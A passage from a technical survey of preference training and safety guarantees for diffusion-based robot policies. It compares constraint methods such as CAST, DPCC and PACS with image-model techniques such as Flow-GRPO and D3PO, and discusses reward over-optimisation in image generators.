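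"Accurate" here means that a label agrees with the benchmark's ground truth, so even a perfect set of labels would contain no information about a user's taste. PGPG is designed to ignore differences of style. It scores each segment against several demonstrations and keeps the best score, so that one valid strategy isn't ranked below another. If the demonstrations include passes on both sides of an obstacle, a good pass on the left and a good pass on the right will both score well, and the method will probably discard the comparison between them as too close.

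Someone could make the labels favour the right by supplying only right-hand demonstrations, but the preference would then come from whoever selected them. PGPG already makes such a selection by using the shortest demonstrations as its references. A user who likes slow, careful movements might have picked others. Luu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may misjudge tasks where the robot has to backtrack.

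### Asking the people who gave the labels

The most direct test of a preference method is to have the people who gave the labels judge the resulting behaviour. AlignDiff's human evaluation comes close, but its evaluators ranked videos by an attribute such as speed. This shows that people can recognise what the robot was asked to do, but it doesn't show whether they like it.

Research on image models offers a practical format for collecting preferences. Li and colleagues showed annotators two images for the same prompt without revealing which model had made each. Two or three people judged each of 500 pairs. For robots, annotators would compare videos of two policies starting from the same situation or, better still, the person who will use the robot would watch two attempts in person.

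In such a study, each participant would label some of the base policy's runs, and the researchers would train a separate policy on that person's labels. The participant would then compare this policy's behaviour with that of the base policy and of a policy trained on someone else's labels, without knowing which was which. If people like a stranger's policy as much as their own, the labels probably improved the robot's general performance on the task and conveyed little personal taste, which a comparison with the base policy alone would not show.

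The researchers should also repeat some of the original comparisons a week later. If people choose the same run only 80% of the time, we can't expect a policy to predict their choices perfectly. Methods like RoDiF could use the error rate to set a realistic tolerance.

If people prefer their own policy 65% of the time, about 85 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Choices by the same participant are not independent, so the study would need dozens of people. Training a policy for each of them would take most of the effort, so it would be easiest to start with methods that adjust only a small vector or steer a frozen policy.

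## Whether a specification met in the plan is met by the robot

When a paper reports that a diffusion policy satisfies a specification, the claim may concern any of four things:

- the plan, meaning the positions or commands that the sampler generates
- the predicted motion, which a model of the robot computes from those commands
- the executed motion, which is what the robot does while it carries out one chunk
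- the whole task, from start to finish, with the policy replanning many times along the way

A robot can violate a specification that its plan meets. Suppose an arm has to stay 5 cm away from a box. A plan can keep that distance by jumping from one side of the box to the other, which no arm can do. A model may predict a clearance of 6 cm, but the real arm sags 2 cm under a heavy pan, leaving only 4 cm. Or the arm may keep its distance throughout a chunk of actions but end the chunk moving too fast to stop before the box.

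If a rule must always hold, the whole task satisfies it when every executed step does. But a rule that something must eventually happen can be broken even when every plan satisfies it. For example, a robot that has to visit the kitchen might plan 12 steps ahead, execute one and replan. If each new plan reaches the kitchen only at its last step, every plan satisfies the rule, but the robot never gets there. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore states its requirement for the closed-loop trajectory, the path that results from all the replanning.

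### Plans that the robot cannot follow

Guiding a diffusion model toward a specification does not guarantee that even the plan will satisfy it. In *STLCG++*, Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) wrote software that computes robustness values and their gradients for all time steps at once, and used it to guide a diffusion model that generates 80-step paths. They tested two formulas, each of which required the path to spend time in two regions. In a batch of 128 paths, 52% satisfied one formula and 62.5% satisfied the other.

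DIFF-MA resamples until a plan passes an exact check, a fix that takes little compute. If 52% of plans pass, at least one of five independent plans passes 98% of the time. But the robot may still violate the specification if it doesn't follow the plan.

Robots often violate specifications that their plans meet. SafeDiffuser's maze plans nearly always met the constraint, but its runs rarely did. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap with temporal formulas. In their largest maze, LTLDoG's direct version satisfied 74% of the training formulas in the plan and 33% in the run. They note that the low-level controller may not follow the plan exactly, and that walls make some formulas impossible, so a plan can satisfy those only by ignoring the walls. The unguided planner had almost no gap, satisfying 13.5% in the plan and 12.8% in the run. This suggests that the controller follows ordinary plans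 well enough, but that guidance produces plans it can't follow.

Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *SAD-Flower*, address this by requiring plans to be dynamically consistent, which means that each planned state follows from the previous state and command. For a model f of the robot's dynamics, they measure the inconsistency of a plan as

V = ½ Σ ‖s_(t+1) − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

where s_t is the planned state and a_t the planned command. Late in flow-matching sampling, the method adds the smallest correction to the velocity that drives V to zero while also moving every state and command inside its limits. If such a correction exists at each step, the finished plan meets the constraints and agrees with the model. This also prevents the local traps that SafeDiffuser suffers from, since a path that jumps through an obstacle is inconsistent. When Huang and colleagues removed the consistency condition,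 the traps came back.

The guarantee covers the predicted motion, so whether it holds on the robot depends on how accurate f is. On a simulated hopping robot, the constraints still held when f was trained on 1% of the data, but violations appeared at 0.1%.

### How model errors enter

Many diffusion policies output commands but not positions, so a program can evaluate a formula about positions only with a model that predicts them from the commands. Zoellner and colleagues train such a model on the same data as the policy. At each denoising step, the model predicts the states that the current chunk of commands would lead to, and the program computes the formula's robustness value for those states. The gradient of that value passes back through the model to adjust the commands. After denoising, a few more gradient steps adjust the chunk again.

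The test used Robomimic's Can task, in which an arm drops a can into a box, and required the can to stay within 5 degrees of upright at all times.

| Method | Runs that broke the rule | Task success | Average tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 84% | 100% | 8.5° |
| Draw several chunks, run the best | 82% | 98% | 8.4° |
| Guidance through the model | 4% | 100% | 1.9° |

These figures are for executed motion in a simulator, so they are much stronger evidence than satisfaction rates for plans. They come from 50 runs per method on one task, so the true violation rate under guidance could be above 10%. Zoellner and colleagues leave formulas that span a long task to future work.

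If the model's prediction of every quantity in a formula is off by at most e, the robustness value is also off by at most e, because taking a minimum or maximum or flipping a sign never enlarges an error. A predicted robustness value of 0.2 metres therefore guarantees that the robot meets the specification as long as the model is off by less than 0.2 metres. Errors grow over a chunk because the model builds each prediction on its previous one. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds 0.1 degrees, the total after 16 steps is 3.6 degrees, so the predicted tilt would have to stay below 1.4 degrees to guarantee the 5-degree limit.

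Guidance makes such errors more likely to matter. It favors commands that score well under the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. It can also push the chunk away from the model's training data, so a model that is accurate for the base policy's runs may be less accurate for guided ones.

If the model's error has a known bound, a margin can cover it. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) presents DPCC, which shrinks the allowed region by γ, the largest error the model can make in one step. At every denoising step, DPCC moves the plan to the nearest one that stays in the shrunken region and is consistent with the model. The robot executes one command and replans. Its next position is within γ of the prediction, so it is inside the original region. The same holds at every later step, provided that a suitable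 plan always exists.

The test used a simulated arm that had to pass six obstacles and some new forbidden areas, which at most about a tenth of the demonstrations avoided. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation.

| Method | Without the margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | 9% | 13% |
| Moving the plan at every denoising step, ignoring dynamics | 7% | 7% |
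| Moving the finished plan once, using the model | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC | 49% | 98% |

The unconstrained policy succeeded in 7% of runs, so moving the plan without regard to dynamics did not improve the success rate. Once the model was in use, the margin mattered far more than whether the method corrected the plan during denoising or afterwards. The model was crude and only added velocity times time to the current position. When the duration of each command in the model was set to four times its true value, DPCC still succeeded in 77% of runs, though the average run took more than twice as many steps. The value of γ came from 100 trial runs, so the guarantee depends on those runs having included an error close to the worst one.

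### Edits that leave the robot stuck

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and changes each action as little as needed to satisfy a constraint. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, object that the filter makes the action safe without considering whether the robot can still finish the task. A small edit rarely matters, but a large one can take the robot somewhere that no demonstration went, where the policy has no data on how to continue.

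In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had learned two routes around an obstacle, and a new keep-out zone blocked one of them. If the robot had already started along the blocked route, the filter stopped it at the edge of the zone. The policy had never learned to continue from there, so the robot stalled short of the goal in 20% of runs. The filter kept a quadrotor out of every no-fly zone, but its changes to the thrust made the quadrotor crash in 56% of runs.

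Their alternative, CAST, selects instead of editing:

1. The frozen policy draws eight chunks.
2. A predictor computes the motion each chunk would cause and, in most of the tests, a few steps of braking afterwards. A chunk is certified if its predicted clearance stays above a margin for prediction errors.
3. Five small networks, trained on earlier runs of the policy, estimate each certified chunk's chance of leading to success. The robot executes the one with the highest average estimate.
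4. If no chunk is certified, the robot falls back on a filter's edit or on braking.

If the predicted clearance is 5 cm, and the robot and the obstacle each end up within 2 cm of their predicted positions, the real clearance is at least 1 cm. This bound does not depend on the networks, so a poor ranking can waste time but cannot make a certified chunk unsafe.

The margin has to hold for a whole run, which is much harder than holding at most steps. If 75 independent forecasts each stay within their margins 99% of the time, all of them will in only 47% of runs. On the Can task, margins set at 99% per step failed at some point in 57% of CAST's runs. Margins calibrated on whole runs were 30% wider. They failed in 4.5% of runs, close to their 5% target, but success fell from 70% to 64%.

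Selection also keeps the robot's behaviour close to the policy's. If a quarter of the policy's chunks are certified, any method that executes only certified chunks has a KL divergence from the policy of at least 1.39. Choosing among eight chunks raises this to at most 2.18. A filter that moves chunks onto the boundary of the safe region has an infinite divergence, because the policy gives that boundary zero probability. The divergence is infinite however small the edit, so it is a poor measure of the harm.

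### Checking that the policy can continue

Certifying a chunk does not prevent stalls, because a safe chunk can still lead the robot to the blocked route. With CAST alone, the wheeled robot stalled in 15% of runs.

Moroncelli and Roveda therefore define the viability of a chunk as the probability that, after executing it, the policy will keep producing certified chunks for a set number of decisions or reach the goal first. A variant, CAST-V, estimates this by simulating four continuations of each candidate chunk, then executes the highest-ranked chunk for which at least half of the continuations succeed. For the wheeled robot, looking one, two or four decisions ahead gave success rates of 80% to 83%. Looking eight decisions ahead, about three seconds, raised the success rate to 99% and cut stalls to 0.4%, because the simulation then reached the point where the robot commits to a route.

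Drawing more chunks lowered plain CAST's success rate from 81% of runs with eight samples per decision to 14% with 1,024. The ranking networks were trained before the zone existed, so they could favour the blocked route, and a larger batch contains more chunks that they overrate.

The table shows the share of runs that completed the task without a violation. "Rank, then filter" uses the same samples and networks as CAST but picks the best chunk before editing it. An effort budget limits how forceful the commands may be on average.

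| Test | Filter | Rank, then filter | CAST | CAST-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, moving obstacle | 58% | 89% | 91% | 89% |
| Can, forbidden pillar | 54% | 88% | 88% | 77% |
| Can, effort budget | 34% | 30% | 64% | 43% |
| Wheeled robot, one route blocked | 72% | 86% | 81% | 99% |
| Quadrotor, no-fly zone | 44% | 69% | 68% | 93% |
| Humanoid, effort budget | 2% | 60% | 57% | 86% |

CAST beats the plain filter everywhere in the table, but much of its lead comes from choosing the best of several chunks rather than from safety. With no constraint, choosing the best of eight chunks raised success on Can from 56% to 91%. Ranking the chunks and then filtering the chosen one gets most of this benefit, and does about as well as CAST when the filter's edit is a small detour. Certifying first clearly helps on the Can budget, where the filter has to weaken the chosen chunk so much that its ranking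 is no longer meaningful.

Viability is the more distinctive contribution. It produced large gains where a safe chunk could lead to a dead end. It hurt results on Can's pillar and budget, where the robot could usually continue from CAST's own choice anyway and keeping options open reduced progress.

Across five constraints on the Can task, other editing methods stayed within 8 percentage points of the filter, except under the effort budget. DPCC succeeded in 40% to 58% of runs, the filter in 37% to 61%, and CAST in 70% to 89%. CAST broke the constraint in at most 0.5% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the filter.

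These low violation rates depend on the model's accuracy. When the wheeled robot's actuators were 30% weaker than modeled, CAST's success rate fell from 81% to 65%, and with the worst of three policies it violated the constraint in 38% of runs. The violation rate was 6.4% for CAST-V and 1.6% for a version that learned viability from logged runs instead of simulating it, perhaps because that version stayed further from the zone.

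The fallback was another weak point. On Square, a task of fitting a nut over a peg, violations occurred only in runs that included an uncertified edit, and none occurred in the 554 runs with only certified chunks. With a 12 cm obstacle on Can, CAST often found no certified chunk and broke the constraint in 32% of runs, about as often as the filter did.

All of these tests took place in simulation. For the Can and Square tasks, CAST-V predicted the future with a copy of the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

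### Braking along the policy's own path

The strongest reply from those who edit a policy's output is to change only the robot's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) agree in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that pushing a robot off its path takes it outside the training data. Their filter, PACS, keeps the robot on the path the policy chose and slows or stops it along that path.

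PACS turns each chunk of actions into a smooth timed trajectory. Up to a thousand times a second, it computes every place the robot and any nearby person or object could reach, given limits on their speed and on measurement and tracking errors. The robot continues only if it could still brake safely along its path. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed this check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so its inputs don't become unfamiliar when the robot slows or stops.

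PACS was tested on a real arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached into the workspace, taking blocks from a person's hand, and putting a fork into a mouth (a printed face in the measured runs). Each result comes from 30 runs. Without a filter, the policies completed the tasks 79% of the time on average, but every run broke a safety limit. With PACS, they completed 80% and broke none. On sorting, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 43% for a filter based on control barrier functions, which pushed the arm away from the person. That difference is too large to be chance, and it shows that editing a policy's actions need not make it worse at the task.

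The simulated comparison is less convincing. Its barrier filter completed none of the runs on Can, whereas Moroncelli and Roveda's filter completed about half, even with a weaker base policy. Both the obstacles and the filters differed, so the barrier filter may have been a poor baseline, which would exaggerate the advantage of PACS. The same caution applies to CAST, which has not been compared with PACS.

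One of Moroncelli and Roveda's tests does support braking. A pedestrian crossed the wheeled robot's path, and the robot used the braking motion from the last certified chunk in place of the filter's uncertified edits. With margins calibrated on whole runs, the filter's success rate rose from 61% to 76% and CAST's from 60% to 81%. Contacts became slightly more frequent, but in every case the robot had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it.

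Braking works if the obstacle moves away. If someone leaves a box on the path, a robot that only brakes will wait until someone moves it. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work. CAST-V can choose another route if the policy can generate one. The two approaches look complementary for a shared kitchen, where the robot could select an action chunk with a way forward, then brake along it if someone steps in.

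### What would settle it

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by a formula | Nothing | |
| SafeDiffuser | Positions in the plan | Small denoising steps |
| DIFF-MA, after its exact check | The plan | Sampling finds a plan that passes |
| SAD-Flower | The predicted motion | A suitable correction exists at each step |
| CAST | Executed motion during certified chunks | Prediction errors stay within the margins |
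| DPCC | Executed motion for the whole run | A bound on the model's error, and a safe plan at every step |
| PACS | Executed motion for the whole run | Bounds on tracking, measurement and the movement of objects |

None of these methods guarantees that the robot finishes its task, and a robot that never moves will usually break no safety rules. A fair comparison would therefore measure executed motion over whole runs and report violations, task success, and the share of runs that stall. All the methods should use the same frozen policy, and those that rank chunks should use the same ranking. The tests should include both obstacles that move away and obstacles that stay.

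Evaluators should then repeat the runs with weaker motors, an unexpected load, delayed measurements and pushes. The results for weakened actuators suggest that methods with similar violation rates when the model is exact can differ greatly when it is wrong. Thirty runs without a violation are too few to separate good methods, because they only rule out a violation rate above about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 such runs.

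The comparison should also include a rule about order, such as "wipe the table only after the cups are off it". The guarantees for executed motion don't directly cover such a rule, because they cover limits that apply at every moment, such as a distance or an effort budget. A program could track progress through the formula, as DOPPLER does, and forbid wiping until the last cup is gone. A filter or a certificate could then enforce that ban like any other limit. Whether the robot clears the table at all would still depend on the policy.

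## What carries over from language and image models

Researchers developed DPO for language models, and guidance, DDPO and Diffusion-DPO for image generators, before anyone applied these methods to robots. The mathematics needs little change because a denoising network handles a block of motor commands much as it handles a block of pixels, but the assumptions behind the methods do not always hold for robots.

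The table below also includes token-based robot policies, which round motor commands to a fixed set of symbols, called tokens, and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words.

| | Language model | Image diffusion model | Token-based robot policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of an output exact? | Yes | No, only that of each noisy denoising step | Yes | No, only that of each noisy denoising step |
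| What do people compare? | Two answers to one prompt | Two finished images for one prompt | Runs or parts of runs | Runs, parts of runs or single states |
| Can a program check success? | For some tasks, such as mathematics and code | In part, such as object counts and spelling | Often | Often |
| What does a sample cost? | One network pass per token | Often tens of passes | One pass per token, plus the robot's time | One to tens of passes per chunk, plus the robot's time |
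| Does an output change the next input? | In conversations and agent tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which controls work at run time? | Prompts, selection, a fixed opening | Prompts, guidance, selection, starting noise | Instructions, selection, inserted tokens | Guidance, selection, starting noise, rough drafts, safety filters |

### Exact probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these, so

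log p(y|x) = Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1))

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36. The DPO loss can use this number directly. For a diffusion model, the loss has to use a likelihood surrogate instead, such as denoising error.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a related difficulty in *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*. People can label only the finished image, because half-denoised images are mostly noise, but training has to adjust every denoising step. Their method estimates the finished image's distribution from a single network pass, which in effect concentrates training on the middle of the denoising process. The problem is more complicated for robots, because one label can cover many action chunks as well as the denoising steps within each.

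Language models compute exact probabilities, but preference training can still make their preferred responses less likely, a failure called likelihood displacement. A more accurate surrogate for the likelihood would therefore probably not prevent the same failure in diffusion policies on its own.

### DDPO, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, the policy gradient through denoising that DPPO later extended to robots. They trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on three separate objectives: smaller image files, larger image files, and higher scores from a model of aesthetic ratings. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three than reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary training with more weight on high-scoring images. Black and colleagues attribute the difference to reward-weighted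 regression's reliance on an approximate likelihood.

DDPO also learns from fresh samples, which an image model can generate quickly. Black and colleagues generated and trained on 50,000 images in about four hours on a cluster of specialised chips. One robot making one attempt a minute would need 35 days to make as many attempts.

Diffusion-DPO learns from recorded comparisons, so it does not need to generate new samples. Wallace and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion XL on 851,000 human comparisons, and human judges preferred the trained model's images to those of the original.

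Yang, Tao and colleagues, in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, went back to training on newly generated images but kept DPO's direct loss. Their method, D3PO, generates two images, has a person pick one, and applies DPO to the denoising steps that produced them. Processing a whole denoising chain at once would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, so D3PO trains on one step at a time. It assumes that every step that led to the preferred image was better than its counterpart for the other image. *RoDiF* makes a similar assumption for robots.

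To improve how well images matched their prompts, 16 people supplied feedback on about 40,000 pairs. Other raters then compared four models on 300 new prompts:

| Model | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Reward-weighted training | 18.7% |
| No fine-tuning | 14.7% |
| Imitation of the preferred images | 11.0% |

Imitation did much better in the cloth-folding experiments, where it matched DPO on average, probably because the preferred examples came from a different source. D3PO's preferred images came from the model itself, so copying them taught it little, whereas the preferred folds were human demonstrations of behavior the robot's reference policy had not learned.

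### Flow-GRPO and its successors

Many recent image generators use flow matching, whose sampler adds no noise and so gives reinforcement learning nothing to explore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by adding noise to each step and correcting for it. In the notation used here for flow policies, with x for the image, a step becomes

x^(τ+δ) = x^τ + δ [ v − σ²/(2(1−τ)) · (x^τ − τv) ] + σ√δ z

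The term x^τ − τv is the network's estimate of the noise still in the image. Subtracting some of it offsets the fresh noise z, so with small enough steps the images have the same distribution as before. ReinFlow adds noise to robot policies without this correction.

The rest of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from language models. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, and each image's advantage is

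Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of four images receive a reward of 1 and the other two receive 0, their advantages are +1 and −1, respectively. The group average replaces the value function that PPO normally learns. If all four images receive the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, and from 59% to 92% on rendering text in images. After training only on prompts for two to four objects, the model's accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Training used 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40, which made it over four times faster without lowering the final reward.

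Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on this work. Much of the research concerns credit, because Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage:

- DenseGRPO predicts the finished image at each step and rewards the step for improving the prediction's score.
- TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO split a half-denoised image into several continuations and compare their final rewards, which isolates the effect of what happened after the split.
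- Pave-GRPO, by Ling, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Pave-GRPO*, keeps the short training chains but divides each step into smaller ones during the update, so that the reward reaches more noise levels without extra images.

Other methods avoid adding noise. Nahim and colleagues describe one, FPO, that estimates the change in an output's probability from its flow-matching loss, and so uses a likelihood surrogate again.

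### When an output changes the next input

An image model's prompt stays the same throughout denoising, and the task ends when the image is finished. Ren and colleagues describe two layers, denoising and the robot's task around it, and image research has studied only the first.

Small defects therefore matter more for robots. If fine-tuning spoils 1% of images, the other 99% are unaffected, but one bad action chunk may ruin a whole run. A full-length Push-T run has 38 chunks, so if 1% of chunks are bad and any bad chunk ruins the run, 32% of these runs fail. This may overstate the problem, because a robot observes the scene again after each chunk and can sometimes recover. But fine-tuning also leads the robot into situations that none of the labels cover, while an image model can keep receiving the same kinds of prompts.

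GRPO's comparison within a group is also harder to reproduce for robot policies. An image model can generate 24 images from one prompt, as in *GARDO* (2025), a method for preventing over-optimisation. Comparing 24 alternatives for every chunk of a Push-T rollout would take 912 continuations, and all the alternatives for a chunk would have to start from the same state. A simulator can save and restore states, but on a real robot someone would have to put the objects back each time. Researchers can instead compare whole runs from the same starting scene, but then all the chunks in a run share one score. DPPO and RECAP avoid the problem by learning a value function.

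The branching methods have the same limitation. Splitting a half-denoised action chunk takes little compute, but finding out which branch is better requires executing each one or trusting a model's prediction.

Robots also have less time for guidance than image generators do. Black and colleagues tested a guidance method that took almost two minutes per image, versus four seconds for ordinary sampling. Guidance raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63. That delay is only inconvenient when generating an image, but a robot has to choose its next chunk of actions while its surroundings keep changing.

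### High scores and worse images

Training an image model on an imperfect reward can raise the score while making the images worse, a problem called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for images that were hard to compress, it eventually produced pure noise. When a vision-language model judged whether images showed the requested number of animals, the image model learned to write the number in the image instead, as in one that had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

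Flow-GRPO controls this with a KL penalty. The table shows the penalty's effect on the three tasks. DeQA automatically measures image quality, and ImageReward predicts human preferences. Both scores come from a separate set of prompts.

| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% (GenEval), 59% (text), 21.72 (PickScore) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
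| GenEval, KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text, KL penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty preserved image quality while barely lowering the trained score. Without it, training on PickScore kept quality high, but different starting noises gave nearly identical images in a single style. The quality scores in the table don't reflect this loss of diversity.

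Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty does more to limit over-optimisation than stopping training early. Black and colleagues cited evidence that the two might be equivalent, and picked by hand the last version of each model before it deteriorated. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO with the penalty could reach the same reward as without it while preserving image quality, though training took longer. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that early stopping doesn't address the causes of over-optimisation. The penalty doesn't remove them either, and Flow-GRPO still exploited its reward on some prompts.

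The automatic scores that researchers use to detect damage are also unreliable. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible faults, such as distorted objects, and the other had none. They measured how often each score was higher for the faultless image, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The result was 68% for ImageReward, 65% for UnifiedReward, 51% for DeQA and 42% for Aesthetic Score. Liu and colleagues used these four scores to check image quality. DeQA did register the severe damage in the table above, so such scores can detect large losses of quality, but they could miss smaller faults such as a malformed hand.

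Hong and colleagues also trained an image model, Janus-Pro, with several rewards. Each reward improved the measures closest to it and worsened others, and combining two rewards only partly helped. In one setting, adding a reward for fault-free images raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Janus-Pro generates images as tokens, whose probabilities can be computed exactly, so these results show that exact probabilities do not prevent over-optimisation.

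The problem remains open for diffusion models, according to *PAST* (2026). *GARDO* measures the average difference between images in a group to detect lost diversity. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) tests its models on a reward not used in training and plots reward against diversity. Robot researchers could use both checks, measuring diversity by the share of runs in each mode.

### Measuring success separately

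Robots have an advantage here because researchers can often measure task success without relying on human preferences or another learned score. Such measurements showed the drop in success in FDPP's Push-T experiment and the frequent failures in *RoDiF*'s Aligning task. Both policies would have scored highly on preference alone.

Image researchers need human raters to detect comparable damage. Li and colleagues asked raters three questions about each pair of images, but such studies are too slow to repeat throughout training. By contrast, a simulator can measure a robot's success after every update.

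A policy can still lose a mode without its success rate showing it, as happened with the tissue-grasping policy that kept only one grasp. This matters more for a robot than for most image generators, because steering and ranking both need different behaviours to choose from.

### Preference training with exact action probabilities

*GRAPE* shows what preference training looks like when a robot's action probabilities are exact. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, fine-tuned OpenVLA, a token-based policy with seven billion parameters. Their loss is DPO applied to whole trajectories that start from the same state, with

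log[π(trajectory)/π_ref(trajectory)] = Σ_t log[π(a_t|o_t)/π_ref(a_t|o_t)]

where o_t is the camera image at time t. Every term comes directly from the token probabilities.

A program generates the preference labels. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each, such as a penalty for approaching an obstacle. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of exp(−total cost), whether the task succeeded, and the log-probability that the policy assigns to the trajectory. For a diffusion policy, this log-probability would itself need a surrogate. The policy is trained on pairs that match the highest-scoring trajectories with the lowest-scoring ones, and the process repeats with new runs.

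On 30 tasks with a real arm, *GRAPE* succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied to single steps and 32.3% for imitation alone. (The gains of over 50% in the paper's abstract are relative gains over the imitation policy.) In simulation, leaving the policy's own log-probability out of the ranking lowered average success from 43.1% to 38.6%, and pairing random successes with random failures lowered it to 34.6%.

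*GRAPE* did better than step-by-step DPO, whereas FlowPRO did better when it compared states one by one than when it compared whole trajectories. FlowPRO uses a human correction to build a better chunk for each state, but a label on a whole run doesn't show which of its steps were good. The difference in results therefore reflects where the labels come from more than the difference between tokens and flow matching.

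Changing the cost functions changed the robot's behaviour. On the real arm, a version trained for safety collided in 30% of runs and succeeded in 54%, while a version trained to complete tasks collided in 39% and succeeded in 58%. Imitation alone led to collisions in 53% of runs.

### Steering by inserting tokens

A user can also steer a token-based policy by supplying the first action tokens and letting the policy continue, much like writing the first words of a sentence and letting a language model finish it. Chan and Kao (2026) do this with π0-FAST, a policy from Physical Intelligence, in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*. The user presses a key for one of six directions, software turns the key press into action tokens, and the policy generates the rest of the action chunk.

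The method depends on how π0-FAST encodes motion. For each joint, a chunk of H velocities a_0, …, a_(H−1) becomes a set of coefficients

c_k = Σ_t a_t cos( (π/H)(t + ½)k )

The coefficient c_0 is the sum of the velocities, so it describes the overall motion, and coefficients with larger k describe finer changes. Because the encoding puts the coarse coefficients first, inserting the first few tokens affects the direction of the whole chunk and leaves the details to the policy.

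Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl and told the robot to pick up a block without specifying which. Inserting one token sent it to the intended block in 38% of trials, and inserting two did so in 100%. With six tokens, the robot took a less direct path and often overshot. Inserting tokens later in the sequence worked less well, which Chan and Kao take as evidence that coarse tokens give the most control. The test partly guarantees this result, because a key press stands for a constant velocity, for which every coefficient except c_0 is zero, so its later tokens contain almost no information about direction.

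Seven users then steered the robot through two household tasks. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% on putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% on swapping objects. The unsteered robot had no human help, so the gains partly reflect the users' knowledge of what to do next. The results also show that the policy could continue from tokens it would not have chosen. When users pushed a diffusion policy's arm by hand, the policy often could not recover.

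RoboPrompt's rough drafts give users similar control over diffusion policies. In both methods, the user supplies the coarse motion and the policy completes it, so this kind of steering doesn't require tokens.

None of these studies compares token-based policies with diffusion or flow policies under the same preference or reward training. *GRAPE* suggests that its method would extend to diffusion policies but doesn't test this. It includes Octo, which generates actions by diffusion, but only with ordinary imitation training. Chan and Kao steer only a token-based policy, while DPPO and ReinFlow have no token-based baseline.

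Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0-FAST would suit such a comparison because they are closely related, but π0 generates actions by flow matching and π0-FAST generates them as tokens. Researchers could train both on the same demonstrations and then on the same preference pairs. If π0-FAST gained more from the pairs, its exact probabilities would be one likely reason, although rounding actions to tokens could also affect the result.
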